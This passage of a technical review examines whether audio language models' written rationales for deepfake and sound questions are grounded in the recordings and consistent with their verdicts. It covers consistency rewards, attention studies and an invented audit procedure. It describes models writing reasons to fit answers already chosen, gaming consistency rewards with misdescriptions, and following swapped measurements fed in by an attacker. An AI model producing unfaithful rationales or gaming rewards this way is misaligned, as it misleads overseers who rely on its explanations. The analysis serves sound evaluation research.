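If a model answers an emotion question equally well in both conditions, it probably relied on the words. On average, 19 open models gained 9.8 points on questions about a recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, but only 3.1 points on questions about patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 27.7 points on the first type and 26.4 on the second, so not all audio models share this weakness.

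The open models may register the sound even when their answers don't reflect it. Peng and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) on the inner layers of two models. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe could tell which of two speech segments was higher in pitch 97.9% of the time. The model's own answers to the same question were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. SARA's low perception scores might have the same cause, in which case "fails to perceive" would be the wrong description.

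Training could repair much of this. Peng and colleagues added a small number of trainable weights to the layers where the acoustic information faded, and trained them on about 104,000 questions about sound. Accuracy on questions about patterns within recordings rose from 35% to 66% in Gemma-4 12B and from 34% to 78% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Accuracy on questions about the words barely changed. The models gave short answers in these tests, so we don't yet know whether they would also write more accurate rationales.

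StepFun's remedy does target the rationales. The developers chose questions that require attention to pitch, timbre or rhythm, and had the model generate several responses to each. They kept those that mentioned acoustic features, contained logical reasoning and gave the right answer where one was available. They trained the model on these and repeated the process. On five benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 83.6%, compared with 68.3% for its predecessor, Step-Audio 2.

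The largest gain, from 59.1% to 98.7%, was on spoken logic problems, which a model can solve from the transcript, so it may not reflect better acoustic reasoning. On MMAU, which includes music and environmental sounds, the score went from 78.0% to 77.7%. The filter also checks only that a response mentions acoustic features, not that it describes them correctly. A response that said a major-key song was in a minor key would pass as long as its final answer was right.

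### Less attention to the audio as the text grows

A long rationale creates another risk, which is that the model starts to rely on its own earlier sentences instead of the recording. When a language model generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens that came before. *Escape the Language Prior* measures the share that goes to the audio tokens. In each of several late layers, it takes the head with the largest share, and then averages over the layers:

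a_t = average over layers of max over heads of (sum of attention weights on the audio tokens)

Here t is the position in the generated text. In the published examples, this quantity starts high and falls close to zero late in the response. The researchers call this pattern "late-stage modality collapse".

Some of the fall is automatic. The bank message has about 250 audio tokens. If attention were spread evenly, their share would be 83% with 50 text tokens in the context and 20% with 1,000. The researchers therefore also compared the attention per audio token with the attention per text token. Let m_t be the share of attention on the audio, K_a the number of audio tokens and K_n the number of other tokens:

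q_t = log [ (m_t / K_a) / ((1 − m_t) / K_n) ]

In 166 responses from Qwen3-Omni, q_t fell by an average of 0.31 when the model stopped describing the recording and started weighing the possible answers. This means that an audio token lost about 27% of its attention relative to a text token. Attention does shift away from the audio, but much less than the raw curves suggest.

Attention only shows where a model could be getting information, so the researchers also removed the audio partway through the response. For 200 questions that the model could not answer without the recording, they gave it the first part of its own original response and had it finish with or without the audio. Removing the audio after a quarter of the response lowered accuracy by 17 points, while removing it after half lowered accuracy by only 6. By then, the text contained most of what the model needed. This is harmless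 if the early description is right, but a model that has wrongly written "audible breaths" becomes less and less likely to use the recording to correct the error.

The training method in *Escape the Language Prior*, called Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO), tries to counter this. It needs to know which tokens depend on the audio, and estimates this from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

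Δh_t = entropy without the audio − entropy with the audio

Suppose the model has written "the pitch is" and must choose between "flat" and "lively". Without the audio, the two words are equally likely, and the entropy is 0.69. With the audio, "flat" has a probability of 95%, and the entropy is 0.20. The difference of 0.49 indicates that the choice of word depends on the audio. For a word like "the", which the grammar determines, the difference would be near zero.

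The measure can miss cases where the audio changes the model's choice of word. If the model assigns 95% probability to "lively" without the audio and 95% to "flat" with it, the audio has reversed the description, but the entropy is the same in both cases and Δh_t is zero. Comparing the two sets of probabilities directly would detect the change.

MAPO gives more weight in training to tokens with a large difference in either direction. It also adds a penalty when content words receive little audio attention, especially late in the response. Its accuracy averaged 73.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.0% for ordinary GRPO. Its answers also depended more on the sound. On MMAU questions that need the audio, replacing it with silence lowered accuracy by 50 points for the MAPO model and 39 points for the GRPO model. But the penalty raises attention directly, so higher attention after training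 doesn't prove that the model uses the audio better. None of these tests checked whether the sounds described in the rationales were in the recordings.

### Giving the model measurements

If a model can't measure a recording reliably, software can measure it and put the results in the prompt. *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a detector called CoLMbo-DF. For each pair of recordings, one genuine and one unknown, the prompt lists features such as pitch and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract). The model writes its reasoning, then gives a verdict.

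CoLMbo-DF was up to 98.7% accurate on ASVspoof 2019. On a newer set with speech from two recent synthesisers, the same version scored 47%, about the same as guessing. Adding such speech to the training data raised its accuracy to 95%. When the researchers removed the features listed in the prompt and retrained the model, it gave every recording the same label. The system therefore needed the listed features, but having true numbers in the prompt did not help it recognise unfamiliar synthesisers.

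Accurate measurements don't guarantee a valid interpretation either, because the text model that wrote the training rationales was given the correct labels along with the features. It was instructed to pretend not to know the labels, but they could still have influenced its interpretation.

SEAR's tool-using agent avoids that problem by comparing each recording with genuine speech only. For every feature, Wan and colleagues computed the median m over genuine training recordings and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. A recording with value v then gets the score

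z = (v − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that pitch variation in genuine speech has a median of 30 Hz and a MAD of 8 Hz. If the bank message has a variation of 6 Hz, its score is −2.0, which is unusually flat but not proof of synthesis. The agent can either receive the largest deviations automatically or choose which features to measure. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni.

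| | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, ASVspoof 2021 | Grounding (1–5), 2019 | Grounding (1–5), 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.3% | 36.4% | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Measurements alone | 17.7% | 41.6% | – | – |
| Model with automatic measurements | 24.5% | 33.5% | 2.03 | 1.36 |
| Model that chooses what to measure | 34.3% | 41.6% | 1.67 | 1.18 |

The automatic measurements improved both the verdicts and the rationales. Letting the model choose worked less well. But on ASVspoof 2019, the measurements alone did better than the measurements combined with the model. On ASVspoof 2021, whose recordings passed through telephone and internet codecs, the measurements alone performed poorly, probably because transmission makes genuine speech deviate from the reference too.

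The grounding scores stayed low even though the agent's text could contain only measured values, probably because the judge compares each rationale with SEAR's reference evidence. That evidence lists the features that best separate fake from genuine speech, while the agent reports whatever is rare among genuine recordings. A true statement about a feature missing from the reference could therefore score badly.

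Measurements also give an attacker or a software bug a new way to mislead the model. Wan and colleagues took 200 recordings each from ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 2021 and gave the model the right measurements, those of another recording, or none. The model followed the swapped measurements without checking them against the audio. They raised the EER by 30 points on ASVspoof 2019 and 18 points on ASVspoof 2021 compared with the right measurements, and by 19 and 27 points compared with none. The right measurements improved the rationales in both collections. Compared with no measurements, they lowered the EER by 11 points on ASVspoof 2019 and raised it by 9 points on ASVspoof 2021, but neither change was statistically significant.

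Another kind of evidence comes from existing detectors. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used attribution methods to estimate which parts of a recording most affected a detector's score. They passed these parts to Qwen3-Omni, which wrote explanations of partly fake recordings. Twenty listeners rated how well audible evidence supported each explanation. The average was 1.75 out of 5 when the model had only the audio, and between 3.4 and 3.75 when it also had the attributions.

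When Qwen3-Omni was given only the audio, 4.9% of the time ranges it stated lay entirely inside the fake part of the recording. Adding attributions from one detector raised this to 49%. But the average overlap between the stated and true ranges fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.24, because the ranges stated from audio alone were long and covered the fake part along with much else. A range of a tenth of a second can easily fall inside the fake part and still miss most of it. The explanations also concern regions that influenced a different detector, so they may be well grounded without explaining any decision Qwen3-Omni would make.

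### Learning from human listeners

*Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning* (Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues, 2026) started from people's descriptions instead. Thirty-seven listeners judged whether recordings were fake without seeing the labels, and explained their decisions. When they judged a recording fake, they also ticked reasons on a list. The researchers discarded the wrong judgements, which left about 124,000 annotations of 41,000 recordings. A text model then rewrote these annotations in the style of a rationale.

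The researchers worried that a model trained on these texts would repeat familiar phrases regardless of the sound, so they added a training stage. In it, they made known changes to the audio, such as noise, gaps and shifts in volume, and taught the model to base its reasoning on them. This made the rationales more varied but barely improved the verdicts.

The researchers compared the model's reasons with the listeners' by dividing the number of reasons that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.63 to 0.65 between the model and listeners, and 0.78 between listeners. The model came fairly close to human agreement, but the listeners often disagreed about individual reasons. Two people can also share a mistaken impression, so a match with a listener's reason doesn't prove that the sound is in the recording.

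### A check for every statement

Xiao and Dang took a stricter approach with VeriSpoof, whose rationales contain only statements of types that can be checked independently of the model. Software measures the loudness, noise and similar properties of the exact audio the model receives. Records of how the researchers processed the recording confirm statements about echo or compression. Labels confirm which spans are synthetic, and information about the generator confirms the kind of synthesiser.

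The table gives the range of results for VeriSpoof-Base. The rows about the signal cover 11 test sets, and the last row covers four sets of partly fake speech.

| Statement | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech level | within 5 dB of the measurement | 95–100% right |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | within 10 dB of the measurement | 88–99% right |
| Clipping (distortion from excessive volume) | correct category | 73–100% right |
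| Bandwidth (the range of frequencies present) | correct category | 64–91% right |
| Synthetic spans | overlap with the labelled spans | overlap of 0.25–0.61 |

Some of the high scores reflect lenient scoring rules. A stated signal-to-noise ratio counts as correct if it is within 10 dB either way, so a model that always gave a typical value might also do well. Similarly, a model that always answered "no clipping" would usually be right if few recordings are clipped. Comparing the scores with those of such fixed answers would show how much the model's descriptions depend on the recording.

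Bandwidth is the weakest of the signal statements, and better wording would not fix it. Xiao and Dang could read bandwidth from the model's audio tokens in steps of 0.5 kHz only 38% of the time, so the finer detail doesn't reach the language model. The main difficulty with the spans, by contrast, is writing them out, since the internal states locate short edits much better than the text does. The overlap rises to about 0.6 when each recording has only one or a few edits.

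An analyst with the bank message could use only some of these checks. She can measure the level, noise, clipping and bandwidth, but the verdict depends only on the synthetic span. To confirm the span, she would need a label, which is what she is trying to establish. Accurate remarks about loudness might make her trust a false span. Errors in the signal statements wouldn't clearly mean that the span is false either, since in one published example the bandwidth is wrong but the span and the verdict are right.

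## Can training make rationale and verdict agree?

Training can make a model's reasons agree with its verdict more often, and in some experiments it removes nearly all the contradictions. The usual method adds a consistency reward when the model's reasons support its verdict. It is much less clear that the model then uses those reasons to reach its verdict.

### Adding agreement to the reward

The four responses to the synthetic bank message used earlier show how the reward works. GRPO makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right verdict earns one point and a rationale that agrees with the verdict earns another.

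| Rationale | Verdict | Right | Agrees | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, robotic pitch | fake | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Lively pitch | fake | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Flat, robotic pitch | real | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Lively pitch | real | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With both rewards, "fake" gains only after "flat, robotic pitch". After "lively pitch", correctness favours "fake" and agreement favours "real", so they cancel out.

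Neither description gains overall in this group, because the advantages for each add up to zero. That changes once verdicts start to follow descriptions. If the next group contains two responses that go from flat pitch to "fake" and two that go from lively pitch to "real", the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the true description, flat pitch, gains. The best argument for a consistency reward is that if it makes the verdict follow the description, the reward for right answers can begin to improve the description too.

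### Four ways to detect agreement

The training software needs some way to decide whether a rationale supports an answer. CESAR, the method in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, counts shared words:

similarity = shared words / number of words in the longer text

It computes this for the rationale and the answer, then for the rationale and the question with its answer options, and adds the two. The second part is meant to keep the reasoning on topic, but it also rewards a model for repeating the question and the options.

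Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a rationale supports its verdict. Suppose the rationale is "robotic pitch suggests fake speech, not real speech" and the verdict is "real". If the software counts each word once and ignores "not", the rationale has six words and shares one with the verdict, so the score is 1/6. The verdict "fake" would also score 1/6, so the contradictory answer and the coherent one would earn the same reward. The rationale "flat, robotic pitch and no breathing" supports the verdict "fake" but scores zero because it doesn't contain that word.

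This measure may not detect even the paper's own example of a contradiction. Ke-Omni-R counted three telephone rings in its rationale but answered "2", while CESAR also counted three and answered "3". A literal comparison finds no match in either case, because "three" is not the same string as "3". The score is also small, since a one-word answer can add at most 0.05 to the reward of a 20-word rationale, compared with five points for a right answer.

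A judge model can handle negation and synonyms. In *Audio-DeepThinker*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model decide whether the reasoning logically supports the answer, and give a reward of one if it does and zero if it doesn't. They use this reward only in the first of two training stages, arguing that the model being trained has mastered consistency by the second.

Huang and colleagues avoid judging the text at all. Their method, ACRE, turns the option-shuffling test into a reward for the pair of answers given before and after the shuffle. In the best version, the extra reward is

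- 1 if both answers are right
- 0.9 if only one of them is right
- 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice
- 0 if it gives two different wrong answers

Including the ordinary point for a right first answer, a model that is right both times earns 2, and one that is right at first but wrong after the shuffle earns 1.9, so instability lowers the reward by only 0.1. A model that is wrong at first but right after the shuffle sees a bigger change, earning 0.9 instead of 0. ACRE therefore mainly protects a good rationale from being penalized because the model picked the wrong letter.

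Cao and colleagues use the entailment classifier described earlier and take its estimated probability that the reasoning supports the answer as the reward. Their method, CORA, also addresses a problem with simply adding the two rewards. Late in training, all the answers in a group are often right. Suppose four right answers have consistency scores of 0.96, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.88. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, a spread as large as that between the best and worst responses to the bank message. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward gains of a few hundredths of a point in consistency.

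CORA normalises the rewards separately before combining them:

advantage = α × normalised task reward + β × normalised consistency reward

The task reward covers the answer and its format. For their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cao and colleagues set α to 1, and β to 0.05 for spatial questions and 0.5 for maths and puzzles. With these β values, the largest advantage in the example above falls from 1.41 to 0.07 for spatial questions and to 0.71 for maths and puzzles.

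### How much agreement improved

Cao and colleagues provide the most complete results. The table compares the percentage of inconsistent responses after outcome-only training with the percentage after CORA.

| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 → 12.4 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 74.9 → 55.5 | 100 → 99.9 | 96.6 → 99.1 |
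| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 → 8.6 | 10.8 → 9.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 | 30.2 → 5.0 | 16.5 → 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 → 9.1 | 25.5 → 25.0 | 10.1 → 15.1 | 32.7 → 24.1 | 31.5 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 → 7.4 | 15.8 → 8.3 | 9.9 → 6.5 | 16.3 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 2.5 |

Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, though often by a point or less. The two larger models improved most on puzzles, where the classifier that supplies the reward is also most accurate. On maths, the classifier misses about a quarter of the inconsistent responses, so many contradictions can receive a high reward. The three increases were all in the smaller models, possibly because their incomplete or empty reasoning leaves little for a consistency reward to assess.

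GPT-5 both labelled the classifier's training examples and judged the final results. If it regularly mistakes some kind of inconsistent response for a consistent one, training could make such responses more common, and the evaluation would count them as an improvement.

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 comparisons, and Cao and colleagues link this to the better agreement. But the smallest model's accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose from 51% to 63% while 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent, so something other than agreement must have helped it.

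ACRE's results are more modest. The judge found the reasons and answers consistent in 87.5% of responses on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, compared with 81.3% and 79.7% after ordinary GRPO. But consistency was already 85.2% and 82.3% before any reinforcement learning, so on MMVU the new reward did little more than offset the drop caused by GRPO.

The share of answers that survived shuffling rose from 50% to 75% on MMVU, but only from 26% to 30% on VideoMME and from 10% to 17% on TempCompass. These results are weak for a model trained on this same shuffling test. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on maths. Generating the second answer increased the computing time for training by about 24%.

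None of these studies measured how a consistency reward affects the rate of contradiction in audio models. CESAR's ablation measures accuracy on MMAU's 1,000 questions. Adding the consistency reward to outcome-only training raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.2%, or six more right answers, when the model wrote a rationale, and lowered it from 74.5% to 74.0% when the model answered in one step. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also may not isolate the effect of the reward, because the model without it, Ke-Omni-R, had also trained on a collection of music. That might explain why accuracy on music questions was 1.2 points lower with the consistency reward.

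GPT-4o Audio preferred the full CESAR model's reasoning to Ke-Omni-R's in 63.85% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. This result reflects all of CESAR's rewards together. One of them is given for using phrases such as "therefore", "suggests" and "considering the options", which could make an argument look more careful without improving it.

He and colleagues trained a much larger model, Qwen3-Omni. After the first stage, its accuracy on MMAR was 70.5% with rewards for the answer and format alone, and 73.1% when they added the consistency reward and a reward for resembling a reference rationale. A score for the logic and completeness of the reasoning rose from 49% to 64%. Because they added both rewards at once, the separate effects are unknown.

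### Reasons written to fit the answer

The main objection to all of these rewards is that they improve coherence but not faithfulness, because a model can earn them without basing its verdict on its reasons. It can reach a verdict first and then write reasons to match. For example, a detector that recognises the bank message by its buzz but writes about robotic pitch still earns both points.

Writing the reasons first doesn't prevent this, because a model's internal state can make one answer more likely before it has written anything. ACRE's shuffle doesn't prevent it either, because the model still has the image or video when it answers the second time. A model that chooses the right answer both times without using its rationale earns the full reward.

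One of Cao and colleagues' examples looks very much like a case of reasons written to fit the answer. The model had to choose whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer in a photograph. Before CORA, it wrote that the cone appears smaller, took this as a sign that it was farther away, and answered "traffic cone" anyway. After CORA, it gives the same answer and still writes that the cone appears smaller, but now concludes that the cone's "size and position suggest it is closer". Cao and colleagues present this as better reasoning, but while the cone's position may be a good reason to think it is closer, its small size is not.

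The results also show that agreement can improve a great deal while accuracy hardly moves. This table averages the five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 53.2% | 12.5% |
| Consistency reward, normalised separately (CORA) | 54.6% | 5.6% |
| Consistency reward, simply added | 52.9% | 3.2% |

Simply adding the rewards reduced inconsistency on MathVista and PuzzleVQA to about 0.5%, but average accuracy was slightly lower than with no consistency reward. Cao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on spatial questions when they used GPT-4o-mini instead of their classifier to score consistency. Inconsistency was 6.0%, compared with 7.4% for CORA, but accuracy was also lower, at 75.3% compared with 78.2% for CORA and 77.8% for outcome-only training.

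Greater agreement can also remove a warning sign, because more wrong answers then come with supporting reasons. On PuzzleVQA, CORA raised accuracy by less than a point, while the share of wrong answers whose reasoning didn't support them fell from 15% to 4%. That loss hardly matters there, because inconsistency was not a useful warning when inconsistent responses had been right slightly more often than consistent ones.

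This matters more on MathVision. Before CORA, inconsistent responses were right 2% of the time and consistent ones 23%, so inconsistency was a useful warning of a wrong answer. It accompanied 66% of wrong answers before CORA and 36% afterwards. Responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 30% to 54% of all responses. These figures come from the four-way split, which conflicts with the main results for MathVision, so their exact sizes are doubtful.

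A consistency reward can favour false descriptions. If a real man records the bank message in a breathless monotone, "flat pitch" followed by "real" scores one point for the correct verdict, and "flat pitch" followed by "fake" scores one for agreement. "Lively pitch" followed by "real" scores two, although the pitch isn't lively. Whenever an accurate description suggests the wrong verdict, the highest-scoring response misdescribes the recording. A model could avoid this by writing that the pitch is flat but that some people speak like that, if the judge accepts this as support for "real".

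### What the proponents can say in reply

CESAR's developers ask whether a model has learned a skill or is exploiting the reward. They answer that GPT-4o Audio prefers the model's reasoning. That preference doesn't rule out exploitation, because a rationale written to fit an answer could also be clear and well organised.

Their accuracy figures are a better reply. If a model only justified an answer it had already chosen, writing the rationale could not make the answer more accurate. This table compares the accuracy of the two kinds of answer on MMAU.

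| Training | One-step answer | With rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 68.6% | 65.2% | −3.4 |
| Outcome-only (Ke-Omni-R) | 74.5% | 74.6% | +0.1 |
| With consistency reward | 74.0% | 75.2% | +1.2 |
| Full CESAR | 73.7% | 77.1% | +3.4 |

The full model does score higher when it writes rationales, so they probably improve some of its answers. The evidence for the consistency reward alone is much weaker, because 1.2 points is only 12 questions and part of the gap comes from worse one-step answers. The researchers also tried a range of reasoning lengths and reported each model's best score on the test questions. As with VeriSpoof, a filler test would be needed to show that the content of the rationale helped, and not just the extra tokens.

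Another reply is that a model can only fit reasons to an answer it already knows. On a hard maths problem it usually doesn't know the answer, and the easiest way to make its reasons and answer agree is to work through the problem and accept the result. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning, such as deepfake detection on familiar recordings. A consistency reward would probably teach such a detector to write reasons that suit each label.

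VeriSpoof's counterfactual training closes this loophole by requiring the model to follow written evidence that conflicts with the audio. A consistency reward alone doesn't create such conflicts, but one could add them by occasionally replacing the model's rationale during training with one for the opposite label, and rewarding the verdict that follows from the replacement. The model could still write false descriptions of its own.

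### Checking the reasons against the recording

None of the four rewards for agreement involves listening to the recording, a criticism that He and colleagues make themselves. They trained a version with two rewards, one for consistency and one, taken from an earlier system, that encourages the model to decide when to think. They concluded that its reasoning was well structured but lacked grounding in the audio. However, their score measures logic and completeness, so it supports the claim about structure better than the claim about grounding.

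Their remedy is the reward for resembling a reference rationale, which the model gets only if its answer is right. One model writes a detailed caption of the recording, and another uses the caption, the question and the correct answer to write the reference. In the first stage, half of the reward comes from a judge that compares the argument in the model's rationale with the one in the reference, and half from how similar the two are in meaning. This ties the reasoning to the sound only through the caption, so only as accurately as the caption describes it. If the caption mentions breaths that aren't there, the model gets a higher reward for mentioning them too. The model that writes the reference also knows the correct answer, which is one of the suspected causes of contradictions.

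Jia and colleagues instead build a reward from the model's own correct responses. They generate several responses to a question, keep those with the right answer, and have a language model list the steps they share. The reward is a weighted average of correctness and the share of these steps that a new response includes. Unlike a consistency reward, it can penalise a poor argument that agrees with its answer. But the language model reads only text, so it can mistake a common explanation for an essential step. If most correct responses to the bank message mention robotic pitch, new responses are rewarded for mentioning it, even if the model recognises the fake by its buzz.

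Fan and colleagues, who include most of CESAR's developers, have since replaced its hand-made rules with a critic that receives the recording as input. Their method, AudioRSI, uses a copy of the model as the critic to compare pairs of the model's responses, and rewards each response according to how many comparisons it wins. Every 200 steps, the current model replaces the critic unless the model's accuracy has dropped. Fan and colleagues argue that a critic without the audio cannot check claims about sound, so it can reward reasoning only for seeming plausible.

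Accuracy on MMAU was 74.6% with an outcome-only reward, 75.1% with a separate audio model as a fixed critic, and 76.1% with AudioRSI. Each figure comes from a single training run. Three people checked four of the critic's decisions and agreed with all of them, including one in which it rejected a rationale for citing a sound that wasn't in the recording. This is the most direct check of grounding in any of these studies, but four cases are too few to estimate how often the critic is right.

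The critic may also favor certain wording. Phrases that explicitly justify the answer, such as "the best fit", appeared in 3.5% of Ke-Omni-R's rationales and 22.2% of AudioRSI's, although no rule rewarded them. Because the critic is a copy of the model it judges, it will also tend to miss the same features of the audio. A model that can't distinguish a flat pitch from a lively one when writing a rationale is unlikely to detect that mistake when judging one. MAPO, which rewards attention to the audio, would not correct this either. A critic that uses measurements of the recording could correct it, at least for properties that software can measure, such as pitch.

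## How would one audit a working system?

Even if a developer has trained a system to make its reasons and verdicts agree, a team that wants to use it still has to find out how often they agree, whether the verdict depends on the reasons, and whether the sounds the reasons describe are in the recording. The procedure below assumes a deepfake detector with two labels. With more labels, the procedure is the same but needs a larger sample.

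### Fix the format, then draw the sample

The audit should cover the system people will use, with the same prompt, model version and output order. If the product gives its verdict first, asking for it last would test a different system. If the output has no fixed format, the team should introduce one before the audit and keep it afterwards. The simplest format is a rationale followed by a line that contains only "fake" or "real", which software can read without interpretation. The team should count outputs that break the format in a separate category, since dropping them could hide the most muddled ones.

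Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt can alter the results. When Wan and colleagues tried different templates for the same question on 200 recordings, the equal error rate (EER) varied by up to 15 points. They therefore averaged each model's scores over both orders of the two answers. An auditor can do the same, or use only the prompt that users get.

Suppose the team has 500 genuine and 500 fake recordings and wants to cover four conditions: clean sound, a telephone line, a noisy room, and compression by a messaging app. Dividing each class evenly gives 125 genuine and 125 fake recordings per condition. Both classes must appear in every condition, because if all the telephone recordings were genuine, the team couldn't separate the effect of the line from that of the voice.

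The fakes should include some from synthesisers that the developer didn't train on, because unfamiliar material can change the results a lot. In Shen and colleagues' study of text models, experts judged 20% of the rationales unfaithful on familiar biology questions and 74% on unfamiliar ones.

The team should also decide in advance what counts as a contradiction and which results would stop a release. Xiao and Dang set a decision rule before testing whether labels for the source of a fake improve detection. They counted two models as equivalent if their EERs differed by less than half a point, allowing for sampling error, and they included "inconclusive" as a possible result. A similar rule would suit comparing two versions of a detector on the same recordings.

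### An invented audit of 1,000 recordings

Software extracts the classifier's verdicts. A judge model labels each rationale, without access to its verdict, as "fake", "real" or "no clear stance". Suppose that, for 1,000 rationales, the judge's label agrees with the verdict in 868 cases, conflicts with it in 92, and is "no clear stance" in 40.

Two people then read all 92 conflicting rationales, all 40 unclear ones and a random 300 of the 868. They read them in shuffled order, without seeing the verdict or the judge's choice. They confirm 80 of the 92 contradictions, decide that the other 12 support the verdict, and agree with the judge about the unclear ones. They find no contradictions among the 300.

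Finding no missed contradictions in 300 outputs that the judge passed is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%. If the judge missed a contradiction in a share p of the outputs it passed, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Here, that could add almost a percentage point to the overall contradiction rate. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Xiao and Dang checked a faster way of running VeriSpoof and got the same decision as the original method on 64 of 64 recordings, which still allows the two to differ on almost 5%.

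The table shows the stances after the human check. Contradictions are in bold.

| Verdict | Correct? | Rationale supports "fake" | Rationale supports "real" | No clear stance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake | yes | 410 | **22** | 18 | 450 |
| fake | no | 18 | **20** | 2 | 40 |
| real | yes | **18** | 426 | 16 | 460 |
| real | no | **20** | 26 | 4 | 50 |
| Total | | 466 | 494 | 40 | 1,000 |

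The contradiction rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. With p for the rate and n for the number of recordings, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.017

so the rate is 8% ± 1.7 points. Narrowing this to ±1 point would take about 2,800 recordings. The formula also assumes that the recordings are independent. If they came from 50 speakers with 20 recordings each, and contradictions had a correlation of 0.05 within a speaker, the sample would be worth only about 510 independent recordings. The margin would then be ±2.3 points, so it is better to have many speakers than many recordings of each.

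Excluding unclear rationales, stance and verdict agree in 880 of 960 cases, or 91.7%. Chance would produce 50.0% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is (0.917 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.83. The disagreement rate is similar for both verdicts, at 8.6% for "fake" and 7.5% for "real".

Whether the verdict is correct makes a much bigger difference. The rationale contradicts 40 of the 910 right verdicts (4.4%) and 40 of the 90 wrong ones (44%). The second figure, the dissonance, has a margin of error of about ±10 points because it rests on only 90 cases. Halving that margin would take about 380 wrong verdicts, or 4,200 recordings at this accuracy. The team can save work by running the detector on a larger labelled collection and judging only the outputs with wrong verdicts.

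Suppose 10 of the 80 contradictions occur on clean recordings, 16 on compressed ones, 24 on noisy ones and 30 on telephone recordings. With 250 recordings in each condition, the contradiction rate ranges from 4% on clean recordings to 12% on telephone recordings. That 8-point gap has a margin of about ±5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rate of 8% applies only to this equal mix of conditions. If 70% of the recordings in actual use come by telephone and 10% from each other condition, the expected rate is 10.4%.

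### Edit the rationales and check the statements

The table can't show whether the verdicts depend on the reasons. To test that, the team takes 200 outputs in which the two agree, 100 for each verdict. It keeps the recording and the question, replaces the rationale, and has the model generate only a new verdict. The opposing rationales should be ones that the model wrote for other recordings, so that they read like its own work. Suppose these are the results:

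| Rationale placed before the verdict | Verdicts that change, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Reworded, with the same meaning | 6 |
| Rows of dots | 12 |
| A rationale for the opposite label | 46 |

The opposing rationale overturns 23% (±6 points) of the verdicts. In those cases, the text can outweigh the audio. In most of the others, something else, probably the audio, keeps the verdict unchanged, though the original rationale may still have had some influence.

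The team can then edit single passages of the rationale, but an unchanged verdict may only mean that the passage was unimportant. Shen and colleagues found that inserting mistakes revealed unfaithful reasoning best in maths, where each step depends on the one before. When a rationale lists six separate observations about a voice, they depend on one another much less.

Auditors can report how often verdicts follow edited reasons, but they shouldn't certify any single rationale as faithful. Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods of detecting unfaithful rationales against their expert labels. Averaged over all models and subjects, the best judge model had an F1 of 62%, compared with 45% for inserting mistakes and 32% for random guessing. The judge scored about 72% on two small open models but only 52% on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, since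 the experts had also decided by reading the text.

Statements about the sound need a separate check. Software can measure loudness, noise, clipping and pauses. For the rest, listeners who don't know the label or the verdict hear the recording and decide whether the described sound is there. People may agree with almost any plausible description, so half of the statements should come from rationales for other recordings. If the listeners confirm 70 of 100 statements written about the recording they heard and 45 of 100 borrowed ones, the difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of ±13. That difference is better evidence that the statements describe the recordings than the 70% alone, because a model that wrote "slightly flat intonation" about everybody might score 70% on both sets.

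### What the results justify

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Few contradictions, and edits rarely change the verdict | The text fits the label but seldom decides it | What does decide it |
| Few contradictions, and the verdict follows the edits | The written reasons can control the verdict | Whether the reasons are true |
| Contradictions mostly accompany wrong verdicts | A contradiction is a useful reason for review | How many errors have supporting rationales, unless the team counts them |
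| Contradictions are equally common with right and wrong verdicts | A contradiction is no guide to errors | Whether the fault lies in hearing or in writing |
| Statements are true, but edits change nothing | The rationale is a usable description of the recording | Whether it gives the actual reasons |
| Statements are often false, and the verdict follows the edits | Verdicts can rest on invented evidence | How often this happens without edits |

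The last pattern is probably the most dangerous, because the output will usually look coherent. The invented detector most closely matches the first and third rows. Checking for contradictions would catch 40 of its 90 errors, but in another 44 the rationale supports the wrong verdict.

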